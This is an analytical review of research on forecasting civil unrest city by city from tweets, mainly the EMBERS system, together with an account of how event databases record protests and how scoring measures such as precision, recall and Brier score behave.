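# Forecasting civil unrest city by city from tweets, and checking the forecasts against event records

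## The forecasting question

Civil unrest forecasting means predicting where and when people will protest, strike or riot. Political scientists have long tried to do this for whole countries, over months or years. Since about 2012, computer scientists have also tried to do it for single cities and single days, with tweets among their main evidence. A model uses the tweets linked to a city up to day t to predict whether unrest will occur there on day t+1, often with a probability. To check the forecast, researchers look up the city and date in an event record, a database that people or software compile from news reports. Strictly speaking, the model therefore forecasts an entry in this database. If newspapers don't report a march, or the database puts it in the wrong town, a correct forecast is counted as wrong.

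Much of this work goes back to the Open Source Indicators programme, which the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA, 2011) announced in August 2011 to help US intelligence analysts anticipate crises. "Open source" here means data that anyone can read without privileged access, such as tweets, news, web searches and Wikipedia edits. According to IARPA's programme page, *Open Source Indicators*, the programme aimed to "anticipate and/or detect" events such as riots, disease outbreaks and political crises, and so to "beat the news". Three teams, led by Virginia Tech, BBN Technologies and Hughes Research Laboratory, competed from the spring of 2012, starting with Latin America. The programme's manager, Jason Matheny, explained the choice of region in AFCEA's *Open Source Intelligence Offers Crystal Ball Capability*. He said that people there had taken up social media early,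 which left a long history to learn from, and that the region had enough newspapers to establish whether an event had happened. Matheny named embassy security and travel alerts among the uses.

Virginia Tech's entry was EMBERS (Early Model Based Event Recognition using Surrogates), described in *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014). From November 2012 it ran without a human in the loop and issued about 40 alerts a day for ten countries. Each alert gave a date, a place (down to the city), the group that would protest, the reason and a probability. The system emailed its alerts to IARPA as it produced them, before anyone could know how they would score. Every month MITRE, an independent evaluator, scored them against the Gold Standard Report (GSR), a record that its analysts compiled from newspapers. EMBERS used news, blogs, Facebook event pages, exchange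 rates and other sources as well as tweets, so its results are not evidence for Twitter by itself.

The team later acknowledged in *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) that both democratic and non-democratic governments could misuse such a system. They also argued that a government with early notice of a grievance might address it before anyone has to protest.

### What counts as civil unrest

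The EMBERS team defines civil unrest as an event in which people protest against the government or another large organisation about specific policies, issues or situations. The definition excludes crime for private gain. In a borderline case given by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, gang members who stop public buses to extort money from the owners are not engaged in civil unrest, but people who later protest against the government's failure to control the gang are. A strike against a private company normally qualifies, because it can disrupt other people's lives and involve the government. A demonstration that an authoritarian government has outlawed also qualifies.

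The distinction therefore depends on the purpose of the act rather than its outward form. This is sensible for a social scientist but awkward for a model that counts words, since tweets about blocked buses may look much the same whatever the purpose.

The definition also sets no minimum size. Muthiah and colleagues note that in Argentina and Chile, mothers of people who disappeared under the dictatorships protest in the same plaza on the same day of the week. These gatherings are typically small, but they count as events for EMBERS whenever they appear in the GSR. A yes-or-no record makes no distinction between them and the March 2015 protests against Brazil's president, which drew around a million people.

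### The task in symbols

Let l stand for a city and t for a day. One city on one calendar day is a city-day. X(l, t) is the input, a list of numbers computed from the tweets linked to city l on day t, for instance how often each of several hundred protest-related words occurred. Y(l, t) is the label, which equals 1 if the event record shows at least one civil unrest event in city l on day t, and 0 if it shows none. The model is a function f that turns the input into a probability for the next day:

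p(l, t+1) = f(X(l, t))

If p reaches a chosen threshold, the system issues an alert. Gao, Ascoli and Zhao (2021), in *Schematic Memory Persistence and Transience for Efficient and Robust Continual Learning*, give as an example a GSR entry for an event in Maracaibo, Venezuela, on 19 January 2013. That entry sets Y(Maracaibo, 19 January) to 1, and a next-day model must forecast this value from the tweets of 18 January. Their method, SMART, learns to make such forecasts for one city after another. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-Task Learning for Spatio-Temporal Event Forecasting*, had posed the same next-day question but trained the models for all of a country's cities together.

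Deng and Ning (2021) generalize the question in *A Survey on Societal Event Forecasting with Deep Learning*. They let the input cover the last k days instead of one and add fixed facts about the city, such as its population. The target can start Δ days ahead, with Δ at least 1, and cover the days from t+Δ to t+Δ+δ. SMART's next-day task is the case k = 1, Δ = 1, δ = 0. Deng and Ning call Δ the lead time, but the EMBERS team uses that term for the number of days between issuing an alert and the first news report of the event, so it is safer to call Δ the horizon.

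The width of the forecast window strongly affects how often the answer is yes. Suppose a city has an event on one day in ten, at random. The answer to "Will there be unrest tomorrow?" is then yes 10 per cent of the time, but the answer to "Will there be unrest in the next seven days?" is yes about 52 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9⁷). A success rate on one question is therefore a poor guide to the success rate on the other.

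### Forecasting, detection and event coding

Event coding turns a report of a past event into a structured row with a date, a place, the actors and the action. Human analysts do this for the GSR, and software does it for GDELT and the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS), two large databases of political events. Event detection looks for events that are past or under way, for example by spotting a sudden burst of tweets about an earthquake. Forecasting concerns only future events. *Event Prediction in the Big Data Era* (Zhao, 2020) defines an event as a triple of time, location and meaning, and a prediction as a triple whose time is later than now.

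Whether a model detects or forecasts unrest depends on which day's label the researcher pairs with the tweets, not on the technique. A model trained on Tuesday's tweets and Tuesday's label is a detector, and pairing the same tweets with Wednesday's label makes it a forecaster. Zhao and colleagues, for example, describe one method as suitable for either task. It gathers new protest vocabulary from the day's tweets and then counts the tweets that contain it.

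A forecast can be scored as correct even when the model has only detected an event that has already begun. If a strike begins on Tuesday and also appears in the record for Wednesday, a model that only detects Tuesday's uproar will get Wednesday right without having predicted the start of the strike. Zhao and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both allow this, because their label is 1 whenever the next day has an event, new or continuing. Under the EMBERS rules, an alert qualifies if its date precedes the date of the news report, so an alert sent on Tuesday could in principle match a march that took place on Monday and reached the newspapers on Wednesday. This is consistent with the aim of beating the news, but it does not ensure that the alert precedes the event. IARPA's *Open Source Indicators (OSI)*, a one-page summary of the programme, gives an average lead time of eight days for civil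 unrest, measured to the earliest news mention.

### From country-months to city-days

Older systems made much coarser forecasts. *ICEWS Events of Interest Ground Truth Data Set* (Lustick, O'Brien and colleagues) records whether each of five kinds of crisis occurred in a given country in a given month. In *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future* (2013), Ward, Metternich and colleagues, who did part of their research within the ICEWS project, forecast conflict by country and month, up to six months ahead. The CIA-funded Political Instability Task Force forecast further ahead. Its model, described in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues) and fitted to data from 1955 to 2003, used only a few variables to distinguish countries heading for instability from stable ones two years in advance, with over 80 per cent accuracy.

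For a single month, a country-level forecast consists of one prediction, while a daily forecast for twelve cities includes about 360. The types of event also differ. The ICEWS list consists of domestic political crises, international crises, ethnic or religious violence, insurgencies, and rebellions, and a teachers' march in a provincial capital may not count as any of these.

A country is too large a unit for forecasting ordinary protest. The GSR data that Zhao and colleagues used contain 1,217 events in Mexico between July 2012 and May 2013, or more than three a day, so it takes no skill to forecast that someone in Mexico will protest next month, or even tomorrow. Naming the city is the hard part, and it also calls for evidence that changes from day to day, as tweets do. Income per head or type of government may help to distinguish a fragile country from a stable one, but they change too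 slowly to show which day a protest will happen.

In 2016, Muthiah and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, EMBERS was the only system that forecast unrest by city and day. Deng and Ning's survey lists several later models that also forecast protests by city and day, in countries such as India, Egypt and Thailand, but these learn from news reports and coded events rather than tweets.

### Training, testing and the basic measures

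Researchers fit a model on one period, the training period, and score it on a later one, the test period. Zhao and colleagues trained on July to December 2012 and tested on January to May 2013. Gao and colleagues trained on the 224 days from 1 July 2013 to 9 February 2014 and tested on the remaining 325 days of 2014. The order matters because, if researchers split the days at random, a model could train on the Monday and Wednesday of a week of strikes and be tested on the Tuesday, which would then be much easier to predict.

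Even a properly ordered test differs from what EMBERS did. In a retrospective study, the test period has already passed, so researchers can try several versions of a model and compare the results. EMBERS sent its forecasts out by email, after which they could not be revised in this way.

The scoring uses a few simple counts. The table below shows ten invented forecasts for one city, with an alert whenever the probability reaches 0.5.

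| Day | Probability (p) | Alert? | Event in record? (o) | Result | (p − o)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | no | no (0) | true negative | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.2 | no | no (0) | true negative | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.7 | yes | yes (1) | true positive | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.6 | yes | no (0) | false positive | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.1 | no | no (0) | true negative | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.3 | no | yes (1) | false negative | 0.49 |
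| 7 | 0.2 | no | no (0) | true negative | 0.04 |
| 8 | 0.8 | yes | yes (1) | true positive | 0.04 |
| 9 | 0.1 | no | no (0) | true negative | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.6 | yes | no (0) | false positive | 0.36 |

Precision is the share of alerts that match an event, here 2/4 or 0.50. Recall is the share of events that match an alert, here 2/3 or 0.67. Raising one usually lowers the other. With the threshold at 0.2, the system would issue seven alerts and match all three events, so recall would rise to 1 and precision would fall to 3/7.

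The F-measure combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.57 here. It is low if either one is low. For example, Zhao and colleagues report that in Paraguay, the models they trained separately for each city had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.17. Every alert was right, but the models missed about five events in six, so the F-measure was only 0.29.

Accuracy is the share of all days, quiet ones included, that the system got right. In the table it is 7/10, but a system that never issued an alert would also score 7/10, because seven of the ten days were quiet. Ward and colleagues tried to predict the civil war outbreaks of 2000 to 2009 with a well-known 2003 model by the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin, who had not built it for forecasting. At a threshold of 0.1, the model caught 15 of 40 outbreaks and raised 245 false alarms. Its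 accuracy was 79 per cent, but its precision was about 6 per cent. Gao and colleagues report their civil unrest results as accuracy.

The Brier score evaluates the probabilities directly, without a threshold. It is the average of the last column, (p − o)², so lower is better. The invented forecasts score 0.145, while a system that gave a probability of zero every day would score 0.30, so the Brier score distinguishes the two where accuracy could not. If the true chance of an event is q, the expected score for stating p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. Forecasters therefore expect to score best when they report the probability they believe. However, a low Brier score can be easy to get where events are rare. The civil war model scored 0.03, largely because, as Ward and colleagues point out, it predicted peace for many countries that stayed at peace.

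EMBERS reversed the scale by using 1 − (o − p)², so that higher is better, and averaged the scores over alerts only. The four alerts in the table average 0.79. Averaging over all ten days would give 0.855, because it would include the days without alerts, most of which were easy to forecast.

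## What tweets can reveal about a coming protest

A next-day forecast can use only the information in its input, X(l, t), so its accuracy depends partly on how researchers reduce millions of tweets to a few hundred numbers for one city on one day.

### From a tweet to a number

Tweets are easiest to locate when they carry a geotag, which gives the device's latitude and longitude. Ramakrishnan and colleagues estimated that about 5 per cent of tweets have one. They also warned that these tweets may not represent the population, because they come from smartphone users, who tend to be better off. EMBERS therefore tried several sources of location in order of reliability: the geotag, then the place name that a user can attach to a tweet, and finally any town named in the user's profile or in the tweet itself.

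This last step mixes the city in a person's profile, where they live or claim to live, with the city named in the tweet, which they are writing about. A tweet from someone in Caracas about a march in San Cristóbal could count towards either city.

The next step is to filter the tweets. The volume-based model, one of five in EMBERS, used a dictionary of 614 words (such as "protest" and "riot"), 192 phrases (such as "right to work") and the names of important people and organisations in each country. It kept only tweets that contained at least three of these terms in Spanish, Portuguese or English. In *Forecasting Social Unrest Using Activity Cascades*, Cadena, Korkmaz and colleagues (2015) report that the same kind of filter, applied to a 10 per cent sample of tweets from May 2012 to November 2013, kept 3.6 per cent of the tweets from Mexico, 6.3 per cent from Venezuela and 1.0 per cent from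 Brazil.

The model then counted how often each keyword appeared in each day's remaining tweets. If "huelga" (strike) appeared 340 times, "marcha" 210 times and "gasolina" 55 times, the input for that day would begin 340, 210, 55. A logistic regression multiplies each count by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. EMBERS used a version called LASSO, which penalises large weights and so sets many weights to zero, leaving only the most useful counts. News counts, exchange rates and other data went into the same equation.

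The volume-based model used counts for whole countries. SMART and the 2015 multi-task models use counts for single cities, so each count is based on far fewer tweets. When an EMBERS model could not identify a city, the system filled in a likely one from past GSR events. It could also replace an improbable city with the historically most probable one nearby. Some of EMBERS's city-level accuracy therefore comes from the event record rather than from tweets.

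Keyword filters also let through a lot of irrelevant material. Sech, DeLucia and colleagues (2020), in *Civil Unrest on Twitter (CUT)*, collected English tweets from 42 countries with a list of 709 keywords and paid people to label them. Only 7 per cent of the first batch had to do with civil unrest. "Guns", for example, can refer to weapons or to muscles. Mishler, Wonus and colleagues (2017), in *Filtering Tweets for Social Unrest*, left out Arabic words that mostly turned up in other contexts, such as *jumhuur* ("masses"), which was common in tweets about football. Their annotators found 62 per cent of the Arabic tweets they read relevant, but they counted anything broadly related to unrest or political instability, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. A classifier trained on the annotated tweets reached an F-measure of 0.88, which is a good result for sorting tweets by subject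 but does not involve forecasting.

### Letting the vocabulary grow

A fixed dictionary of protest terms cannot contain the hashtag of a movement that does not exist yet. Dynamic query expansion, another of the EMBERS models, starts with a few general words and looks for the terms people are using with them that day. Muthiah and colleagues report that it picked up protests in Venezuela in 2014 over a shortage of toilet paper, a term few people would have thought to put in a protest dictionary.

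Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Unsupervised Spatial Event Detection in Targeted Domains*, describe the method in detail. It rests on a circular idea: a term is relevant if it appears in relevant tweets, and a tweet is relevant if it contains relevant terms or replies to a relevant tweet. Let w(T) be the list of tweet weights and w(F) the list of weights for terms, hashtags, links and users. Round k then amounts to two steps:

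w_k(F) = D · A · w_(k−1)(T)

w_k(T) = Aᵀ · w_k(F) + β · R · w_(k−1)(T)

The matrix A has a 1 wherever a tweet contains a given term, and Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. D multiplies each term by its inverse document frequency, which is high for rare terms and low for common ones. R has a 1 wherever one tweet replies to another, and β, normally 1, sets how much replies matter. The method also rescales the weights to keep them from growing without limit.

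This simplified example uses five invented tweets and the seed word "protest". The inverse document frequency is 1 for "protest", 2 for "#megamarcha" and "zócalo" (a city's main square), 1.5 for "football" and 0.1 for "today". Tweets that contain the seed word start with a weight of 1, and the others start at 0. After each round, the method divides the weights by their total.

| Tweet | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
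|---|---|---|---|
| A: protest #megamarcha today | 1 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| B: protest #megamarcha zócalo | 1 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| C: #megamarcha zócalo | 0 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| D: football today | 0 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| E: "see you there", in reply to B | 0 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

In round 1, "#megamarcha" appears in both starting tweets, so its weight is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. "Protest" gets 1 × (1 + 1) = 2, and "zócalo" gets 2 × 1 = 2. Tweet C contains "#megamarcha" and "zócalo", so it gets 4 + 2 = 6 before rescaling, almost as much as A with 6.1. In round 2 it overtakes A, although it does not contain "protest". The algorithm keeps a set of tweets it classifies as relevant and replaces them with higher-weighted tweets from outside the set, so C would replace A. It stops when no tweet outside the set outweighs one inside it. In EMBERS this usually took three to five rounds.

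In real data from Mexico in July 2012, the terms with the highest weights on 13 July included "#Megamarcha", "march" and "15hrs". The GSR records a march on 14 July, so the expanded vocabulary had picked up an announcement one day ahead. But on most of the other days that Zhao, Chen and colleagues list, the event took place on the same day as the tweets. One stray term was the name of the actor Eugenio Derbez, which appeared because a protest happened near his wedding.

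The formal test also measured detection. The system grouped the selected tweets by content and location, and a group counted as a match if it had the same city and date as an event in the GSR. In Mexico, precision was 0.91 and recall 0.49, for an F-measure of 0.64. When the researchers replaced query expansion with a classifier trained on tweets from July to October 2012, the F-measure fell to 0.27. A vocabulary that changes with the day's news evidently helped in Mexico, but an older method of query expansion did better in Paraguay and Ecuador.

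### Announcements, grievances and reactions

A keyword count can rise because people are announcing a march, complaining about fuel prices, or describing tear gas outside their window. Announcements can give the day and place of a future event. Complaints give a reason for protest but usually no date. Descriptions of unrest show that it has already begun, so they help a forecast only if it continues or spreads.

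How much each of these can contribute depends on the protest. Muthiah and colleagues sort events by whether their cause and their timing are known in advance:

| | Cause known | Cause unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Timing known** | Planned events | Recurring events |
| **Timing unknown** | Spontaneous events | Black swan events |

Announcements are most useful for planned events. Tweets may add little for recurring events, such as the weekly marches by mothers of the disappeared, because their dates are already known. These marches fit the grid awkwardly, since their cause is also well known. EMBERS had a baseline model that forecast events from past GSR entries alone, using the place, type of event, group and day of the week.

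Spontaneous protests are harder to forecast because tweets can show a grievance without showing what will trigger a protest. Brazil's protests of June 2013 began when public transport fares rose from R$3 to R$3.20, but they also drew on much older anger about corruption and government spending. EMBERS missed the start of the protests, then tracked their growth. Muthiah and colleagues say the difficulty is distinguishing events that set off protests from events that don't. Tweets about corruption could have raised the estimated chance of unrest for months without pointing to a particular day in June.

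Grievances are also hard to label. Sech and colleagues asked three people to judge each tweet and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.43 on whether a tweet discussed a protest, march, riot or strike, but only 0.17 on whether it expressed civil or political dissatisfaction. If people cannot agree on what counts as a grievance, a daily count of grievances is a rough measure at best.

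Before a black swan event, such as the sudden death of a leader, tweets can't reveal why or when people will protest. Afterward, they can reveal the reaction, and Muthiah and colleagues expect models to be able to forecast how any resulting protest movement will develop once it begins.

Of the 539 tweets about a specific event in the data of Sech and colleagues, 381 concerned an event in progress, 111 a past event and only 47 (about 9 per cent) an upcoming one. The sample covers English geotagged tweets and favours certain keywords, so the exact share may differ elsewhere. Still, a model that counts all protest tweets together is probably counting mostly reactions to protests that have already begun.

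### Finding explicit calls to protest

The planned-protest model in EMBERS avoids this problem by searching only for announcements. In *Planned Protest Modeling in News and Social Media*, Muthiah, Huang and colleagues began by combining four nouns (demonstration, march, protest and strike) with verbs such as "organize" and "plan". Software then found similar phrases by analysing the grammar of sentences that contained one of the nouns and a future date. After an expert reviewed the phrases, the list had 156 for tweets and 112 for news and blogs.

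Each phrase is a rule that allows for different wordings. The rule "plan, protest, 4, English" matches forms of "plan" and "protest" in one sentence with fewer than four words between them, so it matches "The students are planning a couple big protests tomorrow." The system then works out the location and converts the date expression into a calendar date. In a tweet of 10 June 2014, "We'll get together on Friday" becomes 13 June. A tweet must have at least 20 retweets to produce an alert, which removes many idle or mistaken calls to protest.

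The results for March 2014 show what this caution costs:

| Source | Precision | Recall | Average lead time in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| News and blogs | 0.69 | 0.35 | 4.57 |
| Twitter | 0.97 | 0.15 | 2.82 |
| Facebook | 0.74 | 0.03 | 2.44 |
| All combined | 0.73 | 0.51 | 4.08 |

Nearly every alert from Twitter matched an event, but these alerts covered only about one event in seven. Their recall, the share of events they forecast, was 0.33 in Venezuela, which was in the middle of large student protests, and 0.02 in Mexico. There were no Twitter alerts for Brazil that month. The recalls of the individual sources add up to 0.53, close to the 0.51 for all sources combined, so alerts from different sources mostly matched different events.

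An alert could match an event up to 300 kilometres away and several days earlier or later, so these scores don't measure accuracy for a specific city and day. On average, the forecasts were within 1.19 days and 45 kilometres of the event. Lead time is measured to the first news report, so 2.82 days means a little under two days' notice of a march that newspapers cover the next morning.

More announcements exist than the model found. Muthiah, Huang and colleagues examined 288 protests and found that 225 of them, or 78 per cent, were planned, with advance communications in the media. They classified 49 as spontaneous and could not decide on the other 14. Announcements are easier to find after a protest, when researchers can search for it by name, than beforehand, when a forecasting system has to recognise them among millions of other messages.

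EMBERS sometimes failed to recognise dates in public calls to protest. Protesters in Mexico chose 1 December 2014, the anniversary of President Peña Nieto's inauguration, and used the hashtag #1DMx. The software did not recognise "1D" as a date. EMBERS forecast a nationwide event for that day but not protests in individual cities, so it missed the size of the peak. In early 2015 the team changed the tool that interprets dates and translated its Spanish rules into Portuguese. The new rules could not interpret "catorze dias" (fourteen days), among other expressions, and the planned-protest model performed much worse during Brazil's March protests.

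### Activity cascades

Cadena and colleagues looked for the spread of protest talk from one person to another instead of for particular phrases. Suppose Ana posts a tweet that passes the protest filter at 10:00. Ben, who follows her, posts one at 12:00, and Carla, who follows Ben, posts one at 15:30. With a window of four hours, these three tweets form an activity cascade, even if Carla has never heard of Ana. In symbols, the cascade that user u starts at time t is

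C(u, t, Δ) = {(u, t)} ∪ all C(v, t′, Δ) where v follows u and t < t′ ≤ t + Δ

Here Δ is the window, and each pair (u, t) is one tweet. The cascade ends when no follower posts within the window. A second version uses mentions and retweets instead of followers.

The definition does not require Ben to have read Ana's tweet. Both may have been watching the same news broadcast. A large cascade can therefore mean that people are recruiting one another or that many connected people are reacting to the same thing. Cadena and colleagues describe a case that may involve both. On 27 January 2013, people in Brazil tweeted about a nightclub fire that had killed 231 people in Santa Maria. The tweets became part of a cascade, and the next day 35,000 people marched.

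The researchers computed 114 measures of each day's cascades, such as size, duration and growth, and dropped those that largely duplicated others. A LASSO regression used the remaining 13 to estimate the probability of an event in the country one or two days later. In a 21-day test in November 2013, the model was right on 95 per cent of days in Mexico and 76 per cent in Venezuela and Brazil.

They also tested it on June 2013, the month of Brazil's great protests, and reported an accuracy of 0.83. But the record had events on 29 of the month's 30 days. The model issued 26 alerts, of which 25 were right, so its one false alarm fell on the only quiet day. Predicting a protest every day would have been 97 per cent accurate. The cascades did grow sharply during the month and may well have reflected the scale of the unrest, but this test cannot show that they help distinguish days with protests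 from days without.

### Removing social media from EMBERS

Muthiah and colleagues ran an ablation test, in which they removed social media from the data sources and scored the system again. Recall fell by 33 per cent, but precision rose by 79 per cent and average lead time by 30 per cent. The quality score, which measures how closely an alert matches the details of its event, rose by 8 per cent.

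Removing the sources improves three of the four measures because each measure averages over a different set of alerts or events, and the removal changes those sets. The paper gives only percentage changes, so the table below uses invented starting values and 200 recorded events. It treats the reported figures as relative changes and assumes that the remaining alerts keep their matches.

| | Full system | Without social media | Difference |
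|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 200 | 75 | 125 lost |
| Alerts that match an event | 100 | 67 | 33 lost |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.26 among lost alerts |
| Recall | 0.50 | 0.335 | 0.165 lost |
| Average lead time in days | 6.0 | 7.8 | 2.3 among lost matches |
| Average quality, out of 4 | 3.00 | 3.25 | 2.49 among lost matches |

The system loses 33 correct alerts along with 92 false ones, so recall falls while precision rises. The averages for lead time and quality include only matched alerts. If the lost matches had shorter lead times and lower quality than the rest, both averages rise even though the remaining alerts are unchanged. A 33 per cent fall in recall and a 79 per cent rise in precision imply about 63 per cent fewer alerts, whatever the starting values.

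So social media revealed events that the other sources missed, but they also produced many false alarms and gave short notice. Removing news and blogs instead cut recall by 14 per cent and lead time by 55 per cent, and raised precision by 35 per cent. Muthiah and colleagues conclude that a system needs both kinds of source. They suggest that social media carry daily chatter, while calls to protest appear more often in traditional media.

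That explanation needs qualifying, because the planned-protest model's alerts from Twitter were more precise than its alerts from news. The false alarms probably came mainly from the models that use broader Twitter activity. The ablation also can't separate the effect of Twitter from that of Facebook, and its results may not apply to the system that IARPA scored. Precision cannot exceed 1, so it can rise by 79 per cent only from a starting value of 0.56 or less, but the yearly figures that EMBERS reported to IARPA were 0.59, 0.94 and 0.87. The ablation must therefore have used a different period or different settings.

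### Johannesburg, Burayu and 42 countries

*Study of Manifestation of Civil Unrest on Twitter* (Chinta, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) looks most directly at whether tweets build up before unrest. The researchers collected English geotagged tweets from 42 countries in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia between 2014 and 2019. They used a classifier trained on the data of Sech and colleagues to select the tweets related to civil unrest. They examined the days before, during and after two large events.

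The first was the Johannesburg riots of 1 to 5 September 2019. They followed the murder of a taxi driver by an immigrant and, separately, the sexual assault and murder of a student, Uyinene Mrwetyana, on 24 August. On 3 September, almost 30 per cent of the South African tweets in the collection were about unrest. Hashtags such as #shutdownsouthafrica and #aminext spread widely, and the accounts with the most likes belonged to entertainers, reporters and activists. But the share of unrest tweets did not rise gradually beforehand. Chinta and colleagues say this may be because their data is biased or because people need time to settle on common hashtags.

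In Burayu, a town near Addis Ababa, ethnic clashes and looting killed 23 people between 14 and 16 September 2018. Thousands marched in the capital on the 17th to protest against the government's response. Unrest tweets increased sharply on the last day of the looting and on the day of the march, again without a visible build-up. At the peak they made up over 30 per cent of Ethiopian tweets but numbered only about 150. The most common hashtag appeared 12 times. None of the top hashtags named Burayu or the violence, and the researchers had to read the tweets to find out that #etv, the public broadcaster's name, was connected with the events.

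A large volume of tweets was hard to match to specific days' events. The researchers tried to match each day of South African tweets in September 2019 with that day's event descriptions in ACLED, a hand-compiled record of conflicts and protests. They scored the match by reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct day comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. The average was about 0.15, while a random order would score between 0.13 and 0.15 with 25 to 30 days to choose from. South Africans were clearly discussing unrest during the riots, but over the whole month the method could not tell which day's events the tweets were about.

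Chinta and colleagues then trained a model on all 42 countries. Its input was the number of times each of 10,000 words or other tokens appeared in a country's unrest tweets on one day, and its label was whether ACLED recorded a riot or protest there that day. The model therefore detects events by country rather than forecasting them by city. The researchers trained it on data from 2014 to 2016, validated it on 2017 and tested it on 2018 and 2019. They took roughly equal samples from each country and removed place names, because an earlier version had used these as a shortcut.

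| Model | Precision | Recall | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without place names | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| With place names | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Random baseline | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

The random baseline predicted events 29 per cent of the time, the share of country-days with events in the training data. The model clearly beat it. But the precision of the random guesses suggests that about 32 per cent of test days had events, so a system that always predicted an event would have a precision of 0.32, a recall of 1 and an F-measure of about 0.48, slightly above that of the model without place names. This model's precision is better evidence of a signal, since 58 per cent of its positive predictions were right, compared with 32 per cent of random ones.

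Place names helped because they identified the country, and some countries have far more events than others. Without them, the model relied on words such as "government", "casualties", "rights" and "police". For Myanmar, "military" and "rohingya" were also important. These words could plausibly be useful in a new country, though they fit a country in crisis as well as a particular day of protest. The model also did much better on its training data, with an F-measure of 0.73, than on data from later years, so part of what it learned did not apply to those years.

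### Does the signal come only afterwards?

Chinta and colleagues conclude that people use Twitter to react to unrest as it happens or afterwards, which they consider important for anyone hoping to forecast events days or weeks ahead. Their two cases fit this conclusion but are limited evidence for a general claim.

Both cases are large outbreaks that followed violent crimes or ethnic clashes. On the EMBERS grid they are closer to spontaneous events, for which one would least expect advance notice, than to planned ones. The march in Addis Ababa may have been organised, but it came only a day after the looting ended. The comparison also covers only a few days before each event, which is too short to show a grievance growing over weeks or months.

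The sample is also incomplete. If geotags were as rare in Africa as in the EMBERS data, the collection would leave out about 95 per cent of tweets. The language filter would then remove more, including any call to march written in Amharic. Even a complete collection might show no rise in the overall share of unrest tweets before a planned protest. One announcement with 20 retweets is enough for the planned-protest model, but it would hardly change the total in South Africa, which produced thousands of unrest tweets in a day.

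The planned-protest results show that useful tweets can appear before an event, but not that this is common on Twitter. The finding that 78 per cent of protests had advance communications covers all media, while Twitter's recall in March 2014 was 15 per cent. The two sets of findings are compatible if most tweets about protest are reactions and a small number are announcements. In that case, a model that only counts words will mostly detect protests after they happen, while one that looks for dates and calls to action can forecast some of them.

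### Evidence from other platforms

By 2024, people could organise unrest on many platforms besides Twitter. In *City riots fed by transnational and trans-topic web-of-influence*, Verma, Sear and colleagues (2025) used data from about 30 platforms to study the online networks that existed before that summer's riots in several British cities. These networks connect communities, such as Telegram channels and Facebook pages, and a link means one community has shared a web address leading to another. The researchers focused on Patriotic Alternative, a British far-right group.

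In the two years before the riots, the group had built city and regional chapters online, with links to its national channels and to far-right communities abroad. The researchers found 16 of its accounts on Telegram, seven on Odysee and six on Gab. They cite the British regulator Ofcom, which found a clear connection between the riots and activity on social media and messaging apps. In a simulation, removing ten of the group's national nodes broke up the network much more than removing ten nodes at random.

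This is evidence of a capacity to mobilise people, and the authors stress that they did not set out to study riot prediction quantitatively. They combined the links from 2020 until just before the riots into a single map, so the map cannot point to a particular week. They also did not compare cities that had riots with similar cities that did not, which would be necessary to find out whether a denser network makes a riot more likely. Like a grievance, a network that persists for years may help to identify places at risk, but not the day a riot will start.

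The study points to a limit of forecasts from tweets. Ofcom found that closed groups on messaging apps had circulated material identifying targets during the riots. A forecaster who can read only public tweets could not find such messages, even with better keywords or a better model.

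## Event records as the standard of truth

A protest becomes a label in an event record when a newspaper prints a story about it, a person or a program reads the story, and a row with a date and a city enters a database. A mistake at any step can change the label, usually without leaving a trace in the finished row.

### From a march to a row

Suppose 200 teachers march through Maracaibo on a Tuesday over unpaid wages. The GSR will record the march correctly only if one of its newspapers covers it, a coder finds the article and judges the march to be civil unrest, and the row gives Tuesday's date and Maracaibo as the city.

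Whether a teachers' march outside the capital gets into the event records depends partly on how many newspapers MITRE's analysts read. Zhao and colleagues list three leading domestic newspapers for each country, plus a few named foreign outlets. Cadena and colleagues also mention a small set of well-reputed papers per country. But *Open source data reveals connection between online and on-street protest activity*, whose authors helped build the programme's protest database, names the top 100 newspapers in Latin America as the source. These accounts are hard to reconcile.

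Editors also favour some protests over others. In *How events enter (or not) data sets*, Demarest and Langer (2019) review studies that compare newspapers with each other and with outside sources such as police records. Newspapers are more likely to report a protest if it is large or violent, if prominent people take part, or if the organisers have professional press staff. The 200 teachers may have a union to call reporters, but editors can easily leave out a small, peaceful march.

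Coverage also depends on how far the newsroom is from the events. In a 2011 comparison that Demarest and Langer cite, Herkenrath and Knoll found that international newspapers reported substantially fewer protests than national ones in Argentina, Mexico and Paraguay, all GSR countries. Barron and Sharpe found a similar gap within Indonesia, where district newspapers reported more violent incidents than provincial ones. In Nigeria, Demarest and Langer's earlier work showed that international sources under-reported protests in particular, and that this changed which parts of the country appeared to have the most conflict.

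Even when a newspaper reports a protest, a coder may miss it. Kriesi and colleagues, who studied protest in four Western European countries, had pairs of coders go through the same newspapers. Both coders registered only about 60 per cent of the protests. A follow-up project reached about 70 per cent. Coders probably overlook small events most often, because these don't make headlines, so the coders' omissions add to the editors'.

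Software has more trouble with false positives. Saraf and Ramakrishnan (2016) give several examples in *EMBERS AutoGSR*. ICEWS recorded a protest from a report that the Venezuelan politician Henrique Capriles had called off a march in Caracas. GDELT recorded one from an article in which Pope Francis hoped to "demonstrate the power of prayer". Some Spanish phrases contain protest keywords but have other meanings, such as "poner en marcha" (to start something) and "rendir protesta" (to swear an oath on taking office). In Saraf and Ramakrishnan's experience, only about one in nine articles with a protest keyword reports a protest.

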